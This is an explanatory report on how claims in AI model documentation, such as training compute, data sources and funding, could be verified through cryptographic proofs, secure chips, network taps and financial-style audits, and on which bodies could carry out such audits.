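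*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training can hide the data and the model but usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### A cheaper design for large models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can make proofs practical for large models by combining them with sampling. The developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results throughout training. An auditor would pick training steps and individual numbers within them, and the developer would have to prove only that those numbers were computed correctly. If 1% of the numbers in a result were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all the wrong ones about once in 10^20 attempts. This figure comes from the same formula that gives 95% for 300 replays.

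The design could also check a compute claim directly. The developer would commit to a maximum number of FLOP before training, and the proofs would include a running total of FLOP used. For example, a developer could prove, without publishing its model's design, that it had stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their proposed system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass at a meaningful scale. If that is impossible, they would have to rethink the design.

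The first version would cover only dense models, so it would exclude DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture-of-experts model. It would also exclude reinforcement learning, the main method used to train R1.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also acknowledge that mathematics alone can't show that a large run physically took place, because a developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for calculations it never performed. The researchers propose that an auditor install network taps, devices that fingerprint the data passing between servers. The developer would then have to show that its claimed calculations produced that traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also proposes network taps, but suggests checking the evidence by rerunning samples on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup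 in case they improve.

### Chips that log their own work

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement of which program it ran. If a developer and a verifier agreed on a training program in advance, the chip could certify that this program had produced a particular model from data with a particular fingerprint. This certificate would be stronger evidence than the developer's own signature, because the developer would have to break the chip's security to forge it.

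Baker and colleagues report that limited versions of such certificates already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute has also used this kind of hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but the pilot tested a model confidentially and did not monitor its training.

Large training runs are harder to check because they use many chips at once. DeepSeek, for example, used 2,048 for V3. In April 2026, Ansari said the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 could not handle work spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

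Chip security also has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in security features of this kind from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor that monitors everything going into and out of an AI chip. A tamper-proof case would enclose the chip and the processor, and erase a secret key if anyone tried to open it. Processors on different chips could combine their logs to certify that a developer had trained a model with fewer than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

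Estimates of how long secure hardware would take vary widely, partly because they cover different designs.

| Design | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the monitoring processor, added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| AI chips that count their own operations | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread widely | Ansari |
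| New chips designed for verification | Six to ten years before regulators could use them | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a competing method, so they have a reason to expect hardware to be slow. But Ansari also rates both the monitoring processor and operation counting as needing more research, because neither has a working prototype.

Reports from 2025 disagree somewhat about what is possible today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and some of them with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, determined states could get around most technical monitoring.

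Both reports are about governments checking one another, which is harder than checking a company's model card. A company may be unwilling or unable to break into its own chips to make a compute figure look better. H100s already contain counters for the operations they perform. Ansari considers these the weakest option against a determined cheat, because they are meant for finding faults and software can access them. A regulator could still reasonably prefer their readings to an estimate from a developer's staff. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the now-revoked American rules all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures.

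### What happens outside the record

These methods cover only what happens after recording starts, on machines that keep records. A developer could start recording with weights it had copied from someone else. If Huawei built Pangu from Qwen's weights, even a flawless record of its later training would not reveal the copying. To rule this out, either the verifier would have to inspect the starting weights, or the developer would have to generate them from a random number that the verifier supplied.

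Distillation leaves a similar gap. If a developer recorded only the student's training, every entry could be accurate, but the record would leave out the teacher's compute.

Data collection and cleaning also happen before training starts. A fingerprint can show that a book's text was in the training data, but not how the developer got it. If the cleaned text from one of Anthropic's pirated copies matched the cleaned text from one of its scans, their fingerprints would be identical.

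To find unrecorded runs, a verifier has to account for the chips as well as the model. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre lists what its chips have been doing, and the verifier checks that the unaccounted hours are too few for a forbidden run. The records have to be nearly complete for this to work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. If its records covered 95% of them, the missing 4.4 million would be more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The verifier would also have to know about every data centre the developer used.

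None of these records would show who paid for the training run. A chip can certify that it ran for 500 hours, but not whether the developer bought it, rented it or used it with another company's cloud credits. To find that out, a verifier would need invoices and contracts, and perhaps legal powers to obtain them.

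## What would a full audit of model documentation involve?

A full audit would compare each statement in a model's documentation with invoices, contracts and computer logs, then search those records for anything the developer left out. Much of this evidence already exists, but it is hard to get access to it, to know whether it is complete and to find an auditor who doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

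### Two questions about every claim

Financial auditors check whether the things a company reported really happened (occurrence) and whether the company reported everything that happened (completeness). To test occurrence, an auditor starts from the report and works back to the records. If a developer reports 1.5 million GPU-hours, the auditor asks for the invoices. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the records, for example by matching each charge on the developer's cloud bills to the model it paid for.

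Completeness is harder to test because an auditor can't use the report to find what it leaves out. If a developer lists 40 datasets but used 41, an auditor could check all 40 and find nothing wrong. Finding the missing one requires records of everything the developer used, and the developer normally decides which records to hand over. Similarly, the reported compute could match one cloud provider's bills exactly and still omit compute bought from another.

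In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest several ways to find omissions. Auditors could account for all of a company's computing, sample its logs at random, compare its internal documents with its public ones, and protect or even pay whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. They add that physical access, such as inspecting a data centre, can often replace technical methods that aren't ready.

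If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume that the missing record would have counted against the company, which is called an adverse inference. Judge Alsup treated the gaps in Anthropic's evidence in a similar way. Tan and colleagues propose a milder rule for organisations that download models, in which the organisation's software would quarantine a model with insufficient evidence for its claims and list what is missing.

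### Which records to ask for

| Claim | Records the developer keeps | Records that someone else also keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Accounts, grant budgets | Grant registers, funders' payment records, contracts, cloud-credit agreements |
| Compute | Job-scheduler logs, training logs | Cloud invoices, the electricity company's meter readings |
| Data | Download logs, file manifests, deletion records | Signed licences, booksellers' invoices |

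A job scheduler is software that assigns chips to each task and records when the task starts and stops. A file manifest lists every file in a dataset, ideally with a fingerprint of each.

The records in the last column are harder to falsify because the developer would have to persuade the other party to change its copy too. An auditor should get them directly from the supplier or funder, since a developer could edit a PDF of an invoice before handing it over. The other party may still not be neutral. For example, a cloud provider that owns shares in a developer benefits if the developer looks good.

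A developer with its own data centre has no cloud invoices, so its electricity meter may be the best outside record of its computing. Epoch AI's method of estimating power use implies that 1.5 million GPU-hours on H100s would take about 2 million kilowatt-hours. A reading far below that would cast doubt on the reported hours. A higher reading would be harder to interpret, because the extra electricity could have powered other work. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what the chips were doing from their power use, at least if a government was trying to hide it, but more feasible if the verifier could temporarily see the code.

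Completeness is easiest to test for funding, because someone has to pay every bill. If a training run cost $3 million and the only named funder paid $400,000, the auditor can ask who paid the other $2.6 million. This check would miss support that involves no payment, such as free early access to another company's model. The auditor would also need to read the contracts. For example, Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's payments for FrontierMath, and an auditor could not have learned this from the payments alone.

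For compute, the auditor can subtract the GPU-hours in the developer's scheduler logs from those on its cloud invoices. Suppose the invoices list 2.4 million GPU-hours, and the logs list 1.5 million for the final run and 700,000 for experiments and failed runs. The developer could then have left at most 200,000 hours on that cloud out of its logs, or about 13% of the final run. The auditor would still have to check that the developer hadn't labelled part of the final run as an experiment.

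Training data is harder to audit than compute or funding. An auditor could take a random sample of documents from the training files and trace each one to a listed source. If an unlisted source supplied 1% of the documents, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one document from that source. But the auditor would need signed records or a replay of some training steps to confirm that the developer had trained on those files. The auditor would also need download logs and purchase records to see how the developer had obtained them.

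Deletion records matter because developers often discard raw data after cleaning it. A useful record would identify the deleted files, who deleted them and when. Without one, an auditor could face the same problem as the authors suing Meta, who are still trying to find out where nine terabytes of missing data came from.

### Auditing the invented model card

The invented model card from the first section lists 30 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 million GPU-hours on "H100-class" chips. The first two figures imply this much training compute:

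6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips could have performed about 5.3 × 10^24 operations in the reported time if each H100 had run at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Utilisation was therefore about 34%, close to the 35% for both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

The card passes this test, but it would also have passed if it had reported one million GPU-hours, which implies 51% utilisation, or two million, which implies 25%. An auditor could believe either figure, and would need to see much more evidence before signing off on the card's statements.

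| Statement | Evidence that it is true | Evidence that nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | A count of the numbers in the model files | The starting weights, to rule out an undeclared parent model |
| 10 trillion tokens | Training logs and the size of the training files | Logs of post-training and of any repeated passes through the data |
| 1.5 million GPU-hours on H100-class chips | Invoices naming the exact chip, matched to scheduler logs | All other computing accounts, plus logs of failed runs and experiments |
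| "Publicly available web data" | File manifest, crawler logs and licences | Random samples from the training files, all download logs and deletion records |
| "Supported by a public research grant" | The funder's name, grant number and payment records | The source of the rest of the money, including credits and salaries |

If the model is available only through an online service, the auditor also has to confirm that the service runs the model described on the card. A fingerprint of the model file would help.

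An auditor could not sign off on the last two statements as written, because they are too vague to be proved false. Brundage and colleagues report the same problem with safety claims, and give it as one reason outside assessors have mostly measured models instead of verifying what companies say about them. The auditor would need a more precise statement, such as "Grant 1234 paid $400,000 of the $3 million computing bill, and cloud credits from Company X paid the rest." The GPU-hours entry needs a similar revision to show whether it includes failed runs and post-training. These revisions would help readers even before the auditor checked them.

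### How large an error matters

An error is material if it would change a reader's decision. For example, if the true compute were 30% higher than the card reports, it would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the EU would treat the model the same way because its systemic-risk threshold is 10^25. But if a model reported at 9 × 10^24 had actually used 15% more, the error would be material, despite the EU's 30% tolerance, because the model would have crossed the threshold.

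A data source's share of the training data is a poor guide to whether it is material. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers about 482,000 books. At 100,000 tokens each, they would make up only about 0.5% of the invented model's training data. An auditor who ignored sources below 1% could miss them, even though copyright holders and investors would consider them material.

Small amounts of funding can matter for a similar reason. A $50,000 gift would cover less than 2% of the card's $3 million computing bill, but readers would want to know about it if the donor could veto publication. An auditor should therefore set a numerical limit for compute but look for certain kinds of data and funding, however small.

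### How sure the auditor is

Auditors in other industries usually offer one of two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, they do enough work to say that they found no sign of a material error. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say that the statement is correct in all material respects. An auditor might give limited assurance on the invented card's GPU-hours after interviewing the developer's staff and repeating the utilisation calculation, but would need invoices and logs to give reasonable assurance.

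Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audits for leading AI companies. These audits would focus on safety and security, but some of the records they require would also help check model documentation.

| Level | Relevant evidence | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | The company's own statements about training | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
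| 2: moderate | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs, part of the training data | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | All training data, detailed compute accounts | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, tests of the chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

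A level 1 audit would do little to confirm the card's compute figure, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take such claims on trust. Auditors could rule out large undisclosed training runs only at level 3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

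But documentation may be easier to audit than safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, warned that third-party audits and tests for severe risks rely on methods that don't yet exist. Matching an invoice to a scheduler log is ordinary accounting work, which an auditor could do before there is a reliable test of whether a model is dangerous.

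Readers could still expect too much from a signed report. The public has long thought that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, a misunderstanding that Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The two lower levels are meant mainly to catch honest errors, so the report would need to state its level prominently.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits also chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. AI assessors also depend on companies for access to future models, so even an unpaid assessor may hesitate to publish a damaging finding.

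The paper proposes that lead auditors own no shares in the company, disclose other financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between the company and the audit firm. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm that specializes in leading AI companies would struggle to stay under that limit because it would have so few potential clients. Epoch AI, for example, has the technical knowledge to check compute claims, but several of those companies are its clients.

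The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy or the businesses that use the models. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate information, but mainly about things that could lead to an insurance claim. They might pay to find out whether a developer used pirated books, but they have less reason to care who funded a paper. A levy or public fund would be better suited to checking claims about funding and compute.

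### Audits that have examined documents

Brundage and colleagues' review of practice up to December 2025 includes two cases in which an outside organisation checked a company's documents as well as its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did both checks. In one, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues consider this one of the first level 1 audits. In the other, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

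A similar review could work well for training data. An auditor could read the full list of sources and state publicly whether the company's summary was fair, without revealing the list. But METR's two reviews concerned safety and did not audit who had paid for a model, how much compute had trained it or where its data came from. The audited accounts in listing documents cover some of the money but don't break it down by model.

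### Who could do it now

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest existing powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a model's provider. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. It can use Article 92 if the documents aren't enough to show whether the provider has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. Because both powers apply to the provider, the AI Office might need a cloud company's cooperation to see that company's copy of the invoices.

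The AI Office might not use these powers to check individual figures. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said it will focus on whether companies that signed the code of practice are following it, and that signatories can count on "increased trust". A check for missing answers would not catch a company that completed the code's documentation form with wrong numbers.

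OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The agreement is part of a nonbinding accord with the Trump administration (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The auditors could ask for compute and data records, but their stated task is to monitor safety.

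Congress is considering stronger measures. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would also let a federal AI centre limit the growth of models' capabilities or of the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If those inputs included compute, the evaluators would have to verify compute figures to enforce the limit. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

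Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER, which its sponsor has since revised. Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety plans, and the very largest would also have to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time. The bill would ban material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports, and a federal watchdog would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

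That version would have been less useful for checking claims about data and funding. It would have required developers to publish reports on their models' capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, but the summary doesn't mention training data. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this version would have made large developers disclose their owners, at least to the Commerce Department. Knowing who owns a company would help an auditor look for undeclared funders, but it wouldn't show who paid for a particular model.

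People who favour audits disagree about whether governments should do them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should provide independent checks at first, because no independent private market for them exists yet. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they may benefit from a larger private market. For documentation, the government's main advantage is that it can be given legal power to obtain records from suppliers and funders. Private accountants and engineers could then do much of the checking.

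### Objections to an audit

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, particularly the mix of training data. Companies already manage this risk during mergers by letting a small, separate team read confidential files in a secure room. Auditors could also divide the work so that the person checking invoices never sees the data. The risk is greater when one audit firm works for several competing developers, and there are few experts to choose from. Publishing only the auditor's conclusion would protect most secrets, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

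Cost is a serious objection for smaller projects. A level 1 audit at Brundage and colleagues' estimated price would add 10% to 20% to the invented model's $3 million computing bill, and would cost more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1. For Anthropic, which spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months, even several million dollars a year would be negligible. The estimates are very uncertain. They also include extensive safety testing, so an audit limited to invoices, logs and data records might be cheaper. An auditor could also reduce the cost by checking only the claims that affect a regulator's or buyer's decision.

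Precise statements can also expose a developer to lawsuits, as Meta may have found after naming Books3. An auditor may also fear being sued for approving a false statement. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted standards. They also argue that a good audit could help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. A developer that knows it used pirated books still won't volunteer for an audit, so a voluntary system would probably miss the companies with the most to hide.

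Compulsory audits could discourage small companies from releasing models, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Lawmakers can limit this burden by exempting smaller developers and models. The July version of FRONTIER required yearly audits only from developers that had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 56 times the compute of the invented model. Such limits protect small developers but leave most model cards unaudited.

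Developers that publish their data, code and training logs have a good case for a lighter audit, because outsiders can already do part of the checking. Requiring them to pay for the same audit as a secretive company would penalise them for being open. They would still need to show their invoices and funding contracts, which don't come with the model files.
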